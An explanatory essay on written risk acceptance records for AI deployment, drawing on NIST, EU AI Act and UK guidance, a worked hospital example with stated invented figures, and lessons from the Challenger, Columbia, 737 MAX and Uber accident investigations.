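# Written Risk Acceptance Records and Accountability for AI Deployment

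## What a risk acceptance record contains and what it is for

Before an AI system goes into use, someone decides that the residual risk, which remains after all the safeguards, is tolerable. That person often has to write the decision down in a risk acceptance record, which names them, states the risk they are accepting, and gives their reasons. The practice is older than AI and takes many forms. A US federal official signs an authorization to operate before a government information system runs. Engineers explain in a safety case why a system is safe enough for a stated use, and AI developers describe a model's intended uses and limits in a model card. The contents of these documents vary widely, but any of them can later serve as evidence that somebody knew about a risk and went ahead.

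Whether they do more than that is an open question. Writing a record may change the decision or let outsiders hold someone to account after harm occurs. A record can also become boilerplate, text that could apply unchanged to many systems and would not alter a decision about any of them.

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual definition of residual risk, "risk remaining after risk treatment", which comes from an international standard. Risk here means the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and treatment means anything done about it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) defines residual risk more loosely as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this would leave out what remains of a risk that a safeguard has only partly removed, which is usually what the signer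 has to decide about.

### Four responses to a risk

A hypothetical hospital has an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters to a patient's family doctor covering the hospital's findings, the patient's current medicines and the next steps in care. Some drafts contain serious errors. The hospital can avoid the risk by leaving the tool switched off, reduce it by having a doctor check every draft, transfer some of it through a contract under which the vendor pays claims, or accept it.

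The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, guidance for UK government teams from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sets a condition for each response to a risk. Avoiding a risk is appropriate when its impact and the cost of mitigating it are both too high, and transferring it is appropriate when outsiders have better expertise or resources. Accepting a risk is appropriate only within the organization's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it is ready to bear. CDDO also wants the board to sign off the organization's risk appetite before teams plan any treatment.

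In practice, organizations combine these responses. A hospital that has a doctor check every draft reduces the risk, but must still accept the risk that the doctor will miss some errors. Even not using AI leaves some risk, because doctors who write summaries unaided also make errors. NIST's general reason for accepting some risk is that nobody can eliminate every failure, and an organization that tries may waste resources needed for larger risks.

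Transfer deserves some suspicion. CDDO's transfer category includes making end users aware of a tool's limitations and of their responsibility for verifying its output. The only treatment CDDO suggests for hallucinations is a policy that users check the content. But an instruction to check shifts blame to users, whereas an indemnity shifts financial loss. The instruction reduces the number of wrong doses only if users follow it, and the size of the reduction is unknown until someone measures it.

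### The fields of a full record

*Govern*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies NIST's AI framework, has a list that comes close to a template. NIST suggests that documentation cover contact details for the people involved, the business justification, expected risks and impacts, assumptions and limitations, alternatives the organization evaluated, test results, and plans for monitoring and change. The list is meant for documenting AI systems in general. An acceptance record also needs an expiry date and a line on which a person accepts the risk.

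A risk acceptance record begins with the risk, described as an event that someone could count, such as "A summary leaves the hospital with a wrong dose that the tool introduced and the signing doctor missed." This description is specific to one system, and a clerk could count the cases by going through the summaries. "The AI may produce inaccurate output" is too general because it applies to every language model.

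An estimate of a risk's size needs a unit, such as per summary or per week, which scoring schemes tend to leave unstated. CDDO has teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A likelihood under 5% scores 1, and one over 80% scores 5. Suppose 6 of the hospital's 2,000 weekly summaries go out with a serious error. The chance of a serious error in any one summary is 0.3%, which scores 1. The chance that at least one bad summary goes out in a given week is above 99%, which scores 5. The same risk can therefore differ fivefold in score depending on the unit the team chose, which it may never have written down. The weekly likelihood score would also stay at 5 if the number of errors tripled.

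The record next lists the alternatives the signer rejected, with reasons, so that a later reader can see whether a cheap precaution was available and why nobody took it. Alongside these, it should list any compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards that a team offers when a required one is missing. For example, if hospital policy requires a pharmacist to check every medicines list but there are too few pharmacists, the hospital might have them check only the lists of patients on the most dangerous drugs. The record should contain some evidence that the substitute works.

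The risk owner is the person who has authority to accept the risk and is accountable for the result. This field needs a named person rather than "the project team" so that someone can later ask that person why they signed.

Finally, the acceptance should have an expiry date, so that someone reviews it even if conditions have drifted slowly or people have forgotten about it. Without one, a temporary permission becomes permanent because no one has to look at it again. Some changes need a review sooner, so the record should also list the events that require one: a new version of the model, a jump in volume, a new group of patients, or a serious incident.

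### Thinking beforehand and leaving a trace

NIST's guidance describes two ways that writing a risk down might make people accountable. First, it might influence the person making the decision. NIST expects that documenting residual risks will lead a provider to "fully consider the risks" of deployment, and its playbook adds that people who put their contact details on a document may take more ownership of it. Second, it might help people who have to respond when something goes wrong, because an organization that stores its documents properly can find critical information quickly.

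Either effect can occur without the other. A form completed the day after launch cannot have changed the decision to launch, but an investigator may still learn from it who was in charge. A hard argument in a meeting may stop a bad deployment without leaving a written record. The two aims can also conflict, because a signer who expects an investigator to read the record has reason to think harder but also to write vaguely.

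The two purposes also call for different evidence. If records make people think, some requests should be refused, narrowed or approved with extra safeguards. If records help investigators, there should be inquiries in which a record established who knew what and when, and in which the person who signed faced consequences. NIST's playbook is right to use cautious wording ("can", "potentially"), because both effects are predictions about how people behave.

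### Residual risk in the NIST framework and the EU AI Act

NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists outcomes that roughly describe the following process. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The organization determines and documents its risk tolerance. Before deployment, it demonstrates that the residual risk does not exceed that tolerance and that the system can fail safely. It decides whether to go ahead and documents the remaining risks for the organizations that acquire the system and for end users.

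NIST leaves each organization to set its own risk tolerance within an outer limit. Where severe harms are already occurring, significant harms are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until someone can manage the risk. Below that limit, each organization judges its own work, and nothing in the framework's outcomes prevents it from choosing a tolerance after seeing the test results. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and the revision is still in progress.

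The EU AI Act is binding law, backed by penalties. Article 9(5), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to choose safeguards such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organizations that use the system. Providers must also test against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance, which closes part of the gap in NIST's scheme.

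The phrase "is judged" also doesn't identify the person who judges, and Article 9 requires documentation and regular review but no named signatory or expiry date. The judgment falls to the provider, which in the hospital example would be the vendor. The vendor is badly placed to know how carefully this hospital's doctors read drafts. Article 9 does tell providers to consider the training and context they can expect at the deployer's end, but the vendor would still be relying on expectations rather than measurements.

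The duty also does not bind anyone yet. The Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. That regulation was signed on July 8 and entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will apply to stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission's page flags passages that the amendment changed, and flags none in Article 9.

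Lawyers have tried to define "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticizes the Commission's original draft, which covered "any" residual risk, as unworkable. It argues for tests of reasonableness and of cost against benefit, with more say for the people affected. The final text is narrower, covering only "relevant" residual risk and only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or technical information. It still contains no cost–benefit test. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the duty through an older safety principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents. On that reading, the list of rejected alternatives is the most important field in the record, because it is the only place a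 reader can check what the next safeguard would have been.

### Accepted and acceptable

This leaves open whose judgment counts. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accepted risks from acceptable ones, a difference that a signature tends to blur. A risk is accepted when an organization, a market or a majority goes along with it. That does not make it acceptable, because the people exposed may lack information or a realistic alternative. The paper takes this distinction from earlier work by Taebi and applies it to robots that keep learning after deployment, though little in this part of its argument depends on robots.

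They set three conditions. First, the risk must be limited. This depends on its probability and severity, but also on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable those people are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, while a low probability does not make a catastrophic risk acceptable. Second, the risk must be justified, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. Third, the assessment must stay open to revision as circumstances change.

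In the hospital, the medical director accepts a risk that the patients bear. The tool's end users, in the ordinary sense, are the doctors, so a hospital could document its residual risks for end users, as NIST suggests, without any patient learning of them.

The hospital discharges about 100,000 patients a year and cannot negotiate with each one, so it needs substitutes: patient representatives who have a say before anyone signs, a published error figure, and a quick way to report and correct a wrong summary. None of these proves the risk is acceptable, but each is better evidence than the signature alone. A harder problem is that the three conditions do not set a numerical limit, so two sensible people could apply them to the same error rate and disagree.

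### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The tool drafts 2,000 discharge summaries a week, and 1.5% of the drafts, or 30, contain a serious error. Doctors review every draft and catch 80% of the errors, so they miss 6 a week, or about 310 a year. The hospital also promises to monitor the tool by auditing 200 finished summaries a week.

| Situation | Summaries a week | Drafts with a serious error | Errors left after review | Errors expected in an audit of 200 |
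|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned, review catches 80% | 2,000 | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Review catches only 50% | 2,000 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Use triples, review catches 80% | 6,000 | 90 | 18 | 0.6 |

The residual risk depends heavily on the doctors. If they catch 50% of errors instead of 80%, perhaps because months of good drafts have made them less careful, two and a half times as many errors get through, even though the tool hasn't changed.

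The audit would be slow to reveal this. With six errors among 2,000 summaries, a sample of 200 would contain 0.6 errors on average. Even if the auditors never missed one, they would find nothing in more than half of all weeks. With 15 errors, they would still find nothing about one week in five. To expect even three errors in a normal week, they would have to read 1,000 summaries, half the hospital's output.

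Pooling the results over ten weeks helps, because the auditors should find about 6 errors if review is working as expected and about 15 if it has slipped. If errors occur independently and the hospital treats 10 or more as an alarm, it would raise a false alarm about 8% of the time and catch the slip about 93% of the time. But if review has slipped, 90 more bad summaries than anyone had agreed to would have gone out in those ten weeks. The hospital would do better to test the doctors' review directly by planting 50 known errors in drafts, counting how many the doctors catch, and removing the rest before the summaries go out. The doctors should catch about 40 if review is working as expected and about 25 if it has slipped, a difference large enough to detect easily.

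In the last row of the table, use triples but the error rate per summary stays the same. An audit of 200 summaries still finds 0.6 errors on average, while three times as many patients receive a bad summary. No audit of fixed size will detect that increase, so the record needs a separate limit on volume.

Here is the acceptance as many organizations might write it:

> The project team has assessed the risks of the AI drafting tool and put appropriate safeguards in place. A clinician remains in the loop at all times. We consider the residual risk low and acceptable and will monitor performance on an ongoing basis.

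Every sentence of that would hold equally well with 6, 15 or 18 errors a week. With a change of noun it would also do for a chatbot or a scan reader. The same decision can be put so that events could prove it wrong:

> I accept that about 6 discharge summaries a week will leave this hospital with a wrong drug, dose, allergy or follow-up instruction that the AI tool introduced and the signing doctor missed. This assumes 2,000 summaries a week, serious errors in 1.5% of drafts and a review that catches 80% of them. (Doctors caught 40 of 50 planted errors in our November test.)
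>
> I considered leaving the tool off. In 1,000 summaries that doctors wrote unaided we found 4 such errors, or about 8 a week at our volume. Our policy requires a pharmacist to check every medicines list, and we lack the staff. Pharmacists will instead check patients on insulin, opioids or blood thinners. My estimate takes no credit for this.
>
> We will audit 200 summaries a week and repeat the planted-error test monthly. I will suspend the tool if doctors catch fewer than 35 of 50 planted errors, or if auditors find 10 or more errors in a ten-week period. This acceptance ends on June 30, 2027, or at once if the vendor changes the model or we pass 2,500 summaries a week.
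>
> M. Larsen, medical director, January 4, 2027

Because this version states its numbers, a critic can find its weaknesses. Four errors in 1,000 is such a small count that the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 a week, so the comparison with unaided doctors is weak. Forty catches out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate of roughly 66% to 90%, which puts the residual risk between 3 and 10 errors a week. No patient took part in the decision, so the record shows that the medical director accepted the risk but doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

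### Five questions for judging a record

1. Has anyone ever refused or changed a request? Refusals, added conditions and delays all count, and they need a total to stand against. An approver who signs 200 requests out of 200 may be a rubber stamp, or teams may have learned to bring only sound requests. Earlier drafts can help to show which.

2. Does the record state a specific risk? A quick test is to move the text to another system and see whether anything in it becomes false.

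3. Did the signer have the power to say no? A title does not settle this. CDDO prompts teams to check whether the people responsible for AI risk have the right authority, staff and budget, and one might add whether the launch date was already public when the form reached them.

4. Does the acceptance expire? It matters what happens on the day. If the system keeps running while someone changes the date and signs again, the expiry has had no effect.

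5. Does anyone independent check it? NIST recommends regular assessment by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, by independent assessors, or by both. They have to test the claims in the record. An auditor who confirms only that every field contains text and that someone has signed at the bottom would pass the boilerplate version above.

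## Accident investigations: the Space Shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber's test car

Accident investigators can compare a risk acceptance record with the engineering data behind it, the testimony of the people who signed it, and what happened next, which auditors can rarely do. US officials had described the danger in writing and let flights continue before the losses of the Space Shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* and the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. Uber had done little to assess the danger before one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian.

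### Challenger: the seal waiver and the launch constraint

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each booster consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first.

NASA's rules required such systems to be "fail-safe", meaning the Shuttle could suffer one failure and still end the mission safely. By 1982, tests had convinced managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, that the joint flexed open under pressure and could leave the second ring loose. That December they moved the joint from Criticality 1R, for parts that could kill the crew but have a backup, to Criticality 1, for parts without one. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so it needed a waiver.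 The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces the listing behind the waiver, which gives the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew". Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed the waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the next flight. Two officials said NASA approved it so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

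The record looked respectable on paper. It gave a specific failure, its worst consequence and an engineering rationale, and it was signed. But the people who approved it did not believe what it stated. Glynn Lunney, then manager of the Shuttle program, testified that he had expected the second ring to work unless small manufacturing deviations added up. Weeks remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Neither the listing nor the waiver included Lunney's exception. Read literally, the waiver meant that a single ring protected the crew, while the people who signed it thought there were usually two. Staff at Marshall also kept labeling the joint 1R in their problem reports. The Rogers Commission found that one report still had the old label five weeks after the accident.

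NASA then had to decide how much damage to the rings it would accept. The original design allowed for none, because no hot gas was supposed to reach them. After a flight in February 1984 came back with charred rings, the contractor, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could eat at most 0.090 inches into a ring. A laboratory test had shown a ring still sealing with 0.095 inches missing. NASA agreed to keep flying on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, the first of the two rings in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second was also eroded. Thiokol had most recently predicted that the first ring would lose at most 0.070 inches.

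Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until someone had fixed the problem or could show that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint obliged him to address the problem at each flight readiness review, the series of meetings in which contractors and then increasingly senior managers certified a Shuttle for launch, and that the flight could go ahead if the new damage fell within past experience. This in effect made the constraint an agenda item for the reviews, but the Commission found no mention of it or its waivers in any of the briefing papers. NASA's procedures also required Marshall to tell the program's managers about the constraint, and nobody did.

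The constraint then dropped out of the tracking system. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing the O-ring problem, although Thiokol's engineers were still designing a repair. When the Rogers Commission's chairman later asked him why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, which Mulloy later called a mistake. *Challenger* took off five days later "without any record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint". The readiness certificates that Thiokol and Mulloy had signed that month did not mention O-rings, nor did anything else in the review paperwork, which the Commission described as several inches thick.

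This trail let the investigators identify who had waived what and when. They could also show that Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two senior officials responsible for the launch, had not known of the constraint, and they thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. Another finding makes that judgment less certain. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of ring damage. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but no repair followed.

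The August briefing did make further flights conditional on technicians testing every joint for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch. The condition probably did harm. The high-pressure air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage or heating was 12% at a test pressure of 50 pounds, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Thiokol and NASA witnesses admitted they had known the test could make such holes. Someone has to check that a condition reduces the risk, because an acceptance with a condition looks more careful even when the condition doesn't help.

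### Normalization of deviance

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to relax the standard for the next flight. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission charged that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to inform senior officials or act promptly.

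The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same history at length and disagreed with much of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her phrase "normalization of deviance" describes how a group comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. In her account, engineers repeatedly see a sign of danger, such as a burned ring, formally acknowledge it, investigate it, find reasons to think it tolerable and record that they accept it. Once the Shuttle has flown and returned, the accepted damage becomes the baseline for judging the next case. People therefore have to defend only a small change from the last flight at each step, rather than the total departure from the original design.

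Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers followed NASA's rules in good faith, and that those rules allowed the risk. This is nearly the opposite of habitual rule-breaking, which is what people often mean by her phrase "normalization of deviance". Every Criticality 1 part needed a waiver to fly, so a waiver did not show that somebody was dodging a requirement. The outsiders on the Commission took "waived" to mean "set aside", but inside NASA it meant that people had followed the procedure for accepting a risk. Mulloy's testimony about what a constraint meant fits Vaughan's reading well.

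Vaughan's account fits the last six months before the launch less well. Marshall broke a written rule when it failed to report the constraint upward, and Russell's request to close the problem was hardly an engineering judgment. Some engineers also did not see the damage as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure could cause "loss of human life". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the joints colder than 53°F, and their management overruled them. Vaughan's account is convincing for the years in which NASA grew more tolerant of damage. The Commission's account is convincing for the later period, when explicit warnings went no further than Marshall and Thiokol.

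The disagreement affects what a risk record should include. Honest reporting would have fixed the problem if the cause was concealment. But if Vaughan is right, honest people can complete every form and still accept a risk that none of them would have accepted at the start. Comparing each flight with the last one will not reveal this. The form would have to show how far the system now is from its original requirement.

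### Columbia: 3,233 waivers and a piece of foam

*Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The investigators looked for normalization of deviance in both Shuttle accidents, as Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) noted.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards. Of these, 4,222 were in the two categories for failures that could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. During that time NASA had cut the workforce, handed much of the work to a single contractor and put off most of the planned safety upgrades, so many of the waivers rested on conditions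 that had changed. The waivers were also hard to check, because only the most expert users could work the waiver section of NASA's database.

The reasons on file were often weak. An outside committee warned in 1988 that NASA's rationales for keeping critical items seemed biased toward proving the design safe. Fifteen years later, the board found many hazard reports with wording such as "based on experience from previous flights this hazard is an 'Accepted Risk'". This wording is boilerplate because it could apply to any hazard that had not yet caused a death.

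Foam falling from the Shuttle's external tank was one of these hazards. The Shuttle's specification barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, yet *Columbia* needed more than 300 new tiles after its first flight in 1981. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified seven flights on which foam came off this ramp.

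| Launch | Flight | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | STS-7 | Repaired the orbiter and closed the problem |
| January 1990 | STS-32R | Blamed gas trapped in the foam and made vent holes |
| June 1992 | STS-50 | One office accepted the risk, another found no safety issue |
| October 1992 | STS-52 | Did not notice the loss until 2003 |
| March 1994 | STS-62 | Did not notice the loss until 2003 |
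| October 2002 | STS-112 | Ordered a study, then let the deadline slip past two more flights |
| January 2003 | STS-107 | Classed the strike as a maintenance matter; *Columbia* was lost |

The written acceptance began with the 1992 entry. NASA's Integration Office, which was meant to look at the Shuttle as a whole, closed its file on the damage two days before the next flight by calling it an "accepted flight risk", and gave its reasons in Hazard Report 37. The office in charge of the tank closed its own file on the same event as "not considered a flight or safety issue". The two labels are incompatible because NASA defined an accepted risk as a tolerable threat, and a matter with no safety-of-flight issue as posing no threat.

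Neither label was justified. Under NASA's definition, a threat could count as an accepted risk only if people understood it and thought the circumstances were unlikely to recur. Foam kept coming off, and engineers did not know why. The definition was sound, and anyone who applied it would have had to reject the "accepted risk" label.

NASA reviewed the risk of foam loss on October 31, 2002, at the readiness review for STS-113, the last shuttle mission before *Columbia*'s final flight. On the previous flight, a chunk of foam from the external tank's bipod ramp had struck a booster. The tank project argued in its slides that foam had never caused serious damage in 112 flights, that experienced people had applied it, and that the ramp's design had not changed. The claim about the design was false. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area.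 It had counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew of, and had treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked at the 72 flights with usable pictures and found seven losses, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of losing foam at least once in the next two flights was 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's estimate.

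At the review, NASA's head of safety questioned both Hazard Report 37 and the tank project's reasoning, and the meeting agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". With the new label, NASA at least acknowledged a threat, but it altered nothing on the tank for the next two flights and did not update the hazard report. It had no procedure requiring an update after an anomaly.

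While *Columbia* was in orbit, the head of the team managing the mission asked for the reasoning used to clear STS-113 for flight and called it "lousy" in an email, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. She had attended the October review. Managers still turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the damage. The board concluded that the October decision had made it easy for them to treat the new strike as a maintenance problem. It also described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew if NASA had recognized the damage early. Managers relied on the earlier acceptance as a precedent even though the head of their team had judged its reasoning weak.

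NASA had reorganized its safety offices after the *Challenger* accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that three earlier problems had returned before the *Columbia* accident: too little concern when the shuttle behaved unexpectedly, a silent safety program and schedule pressure.

### The 737 MAX: an estimate of 15 more crashes

The Shuttle's records were weak partly because they contained so few numbers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, produced a very precise number after Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led a flight control program called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

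The FAA acted before it had a formal estimate of the risk. On November 7 it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the existing procedure for a plane that pitches down without a command. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America, though Boeing described the program to airlines separately. *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (Roll Call, 2019) dates the FAA's formal risk analysis to December 3. The FAA later said it had used the analysis to validate the directive.

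In the FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), analysts estimate and multiply four things: how much flying a fleet has left, how often a fault will occur, how often the fault will end in disaster, and how many people will die each time. For the MAX, the result was 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's service life if nobody fixed the flaw, or about 190 deaths per crash, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Over a service life of 30 to 45 years, that is a crash every two or three years.

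The least certain input was how pilots would behave. The FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the FAA used the same figure in its lifetime total, it expected about 1,540 malfunctions and was counting on pilots to prevent a crash in all but 15 of them. If 1 crew in 10 failed instead of 1 in 100, the total would be ten times as high, at 154 crashes.

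There was already some evidence against the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. Pilots were known to have faced it on two consecutive flights of the same aircraft, of which the first landed safely and the second crashed. Under the assumption, the chance of any crash in two encounters is about 2%. The FAA could reply that the directive would help later crews, and that other crews might have recovered without anyone reporting the fault. But both replies needed testing, for instance by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms that the fault sets off.

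The FAA's decision to let the planes fly can reasonably be defended. The estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades, whereas the FAA was deciding about the months until Boeing could change the software. Spread evenly, the estimate implies roughly a one in ten chance of a crash in the 14 weeks after December 3. The implied risk was actually lower because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet, and the directive was supposed to reduce it further. An official who believed the 99% figure could honestly have thought the interim risk was small. The weakness of the decision was that it depended so heavily on that untested figure.

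On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault and crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. By then the plane had averaged about two fatal accidents per million flights, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737 model, according to *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a *Wall Street Journal* story reposted by ProgramBusiness.

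The public learned of the estimate only after the second crash. The *Journal* reported parts of it in July 2019, and the House Transportation Committee released the document on December 11, as FlightGlobal reported. At that day's hearing the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, defended the directive as "immediate aggressive action", although he had taken office in August 2019 and had not been in charge when the FAA made the decision. Congress could see from the document what the FAA had calculated but still had to find out which officials had seen it, and the committee's final report includes a section headed "TARAM Risk Analysis: Who Knew?"

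The estimate did lead to a change in the method behind it. Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM, and in 2022 the reviewers criticized the FAA for using subjective judgments in place of data. The decimal place in "15.4" implied that the FAA knew more about pilots than it did, although the figure looks more rigorous than the Shuttle program's "based on experience".

### Uber: choices without a risk assessment

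On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making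 the car brake violently. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the car was designed to sound a warning and slow gently instead of braking fully. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving.

This left the human operator to handle emergencies. In late 2017 Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

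Uber had a reason for each choice, since needless hard braking is also dangerous and the company had found other ways to do the second operator's paperwork. Together, though, the choices were much riskier than either looked alone, because Uber was relying more on human attention while removing the colleague who might have noticed when it lapsed. The remaining operator was the compensating control for the missing braking. In a risk acceptance record, Uber would have had to state how attentive it expected a lone operator to be after hours of uneventful driving, and on what evidence.

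Uber's test division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", poor supervision of operators and weak state oversight. Data from the car let investigators reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second, but they had no record comparable to Weeks's signature or Mulloy's waivers, and they attributed the safety decisions to the company as a whole.

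Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. A signed acceptance of the one-operator policy might have drawn more attention to Uber's managers, though the Shuttle cases give little reason to think so. Mulloy's name was on his waivers, and he faced hard questions in public but no criminal charge.

A written risk assessment before the crash might have done more good at Uber than at NASA, because Uber's remedies were easier to make. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. NASA's engineers faced years of redesign, and their managers had a strong motive to find the risk acceptable. Uber could have made its changes within months, so a manager who had to list the alternatives would have had less reason to reject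 them. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety self-assessment from any company testing self-driving cars on public roads. These assessments were voluntary at the time, and Uber published its first one eight months after the crash.

### What accident evidence leaves out

Accident investigators study accepted risks that ended in disaster, and knowing the outcome makes a vague rationale look damning. To tell whether vagueness is a warning sign, they would have to check how often equally vague rationales appear in the files of systems that never failed. The same caution applies to the inquiries into a British Nimrod aircraft and the 2015 data breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which also followed disasters.

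The *Challenger* case shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead. On the night before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast for the morning, managers looked at past O-ring damage and temperature but considered only the flights that had damage. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, 3 had damaged or overheated rings, while all 4 flights at 63°F or colder did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

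Accident reports leave out most of the risks that people accepted without harm. NASA had 3,233 waivers, and the Shuttle program had lost two of its 113 missions up to and including *Columbia*'s last flight, so the great majority of the waivers had never led to a disaster. Some may have been excellent decisions. Others may have been as poor as the decision to accept foam loss, and NASA was simply lucky, as it was on the six known flights before *Columbia*'s last when foam came off the left bipod ramp. The finding that 36% of waivers had gone ten years without a review is valuable because it covers all of them, not just those behind an accident. But nobody has shown that the neglected waivers caused more trouble than the others.

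The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with organizations that had good safety records. One was SUBSAFE, the US Navy program set up after the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963 to certify submarines against flooding. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and a program manager who wants one needs approval from separate technical and compliance authorities. At NASA, the managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled the waivers. The contrast is suggestive, but the board chose SUBSAFE because it had succeeded, so this comparison is also affected by selection. Neither group would include an organization that waived requirements freely and never had an accident.

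The board's best comparison covers successful launches as well as failures. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US Air Force, independently checks each Air Force launch and sends a formal letter stating whether the vehicle is ready. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and budgets also differed, so the letter can't explain the whole gap, and the important part seems to be the engineering review behind it, done by people with no stake in the schedule. A fairer test of the records themselves would take a random sample of old risk acceptances, have engineers grade the reasoning without knowing the outcomes, and check whether the badly reasoned ones had led to more failures and near misses.

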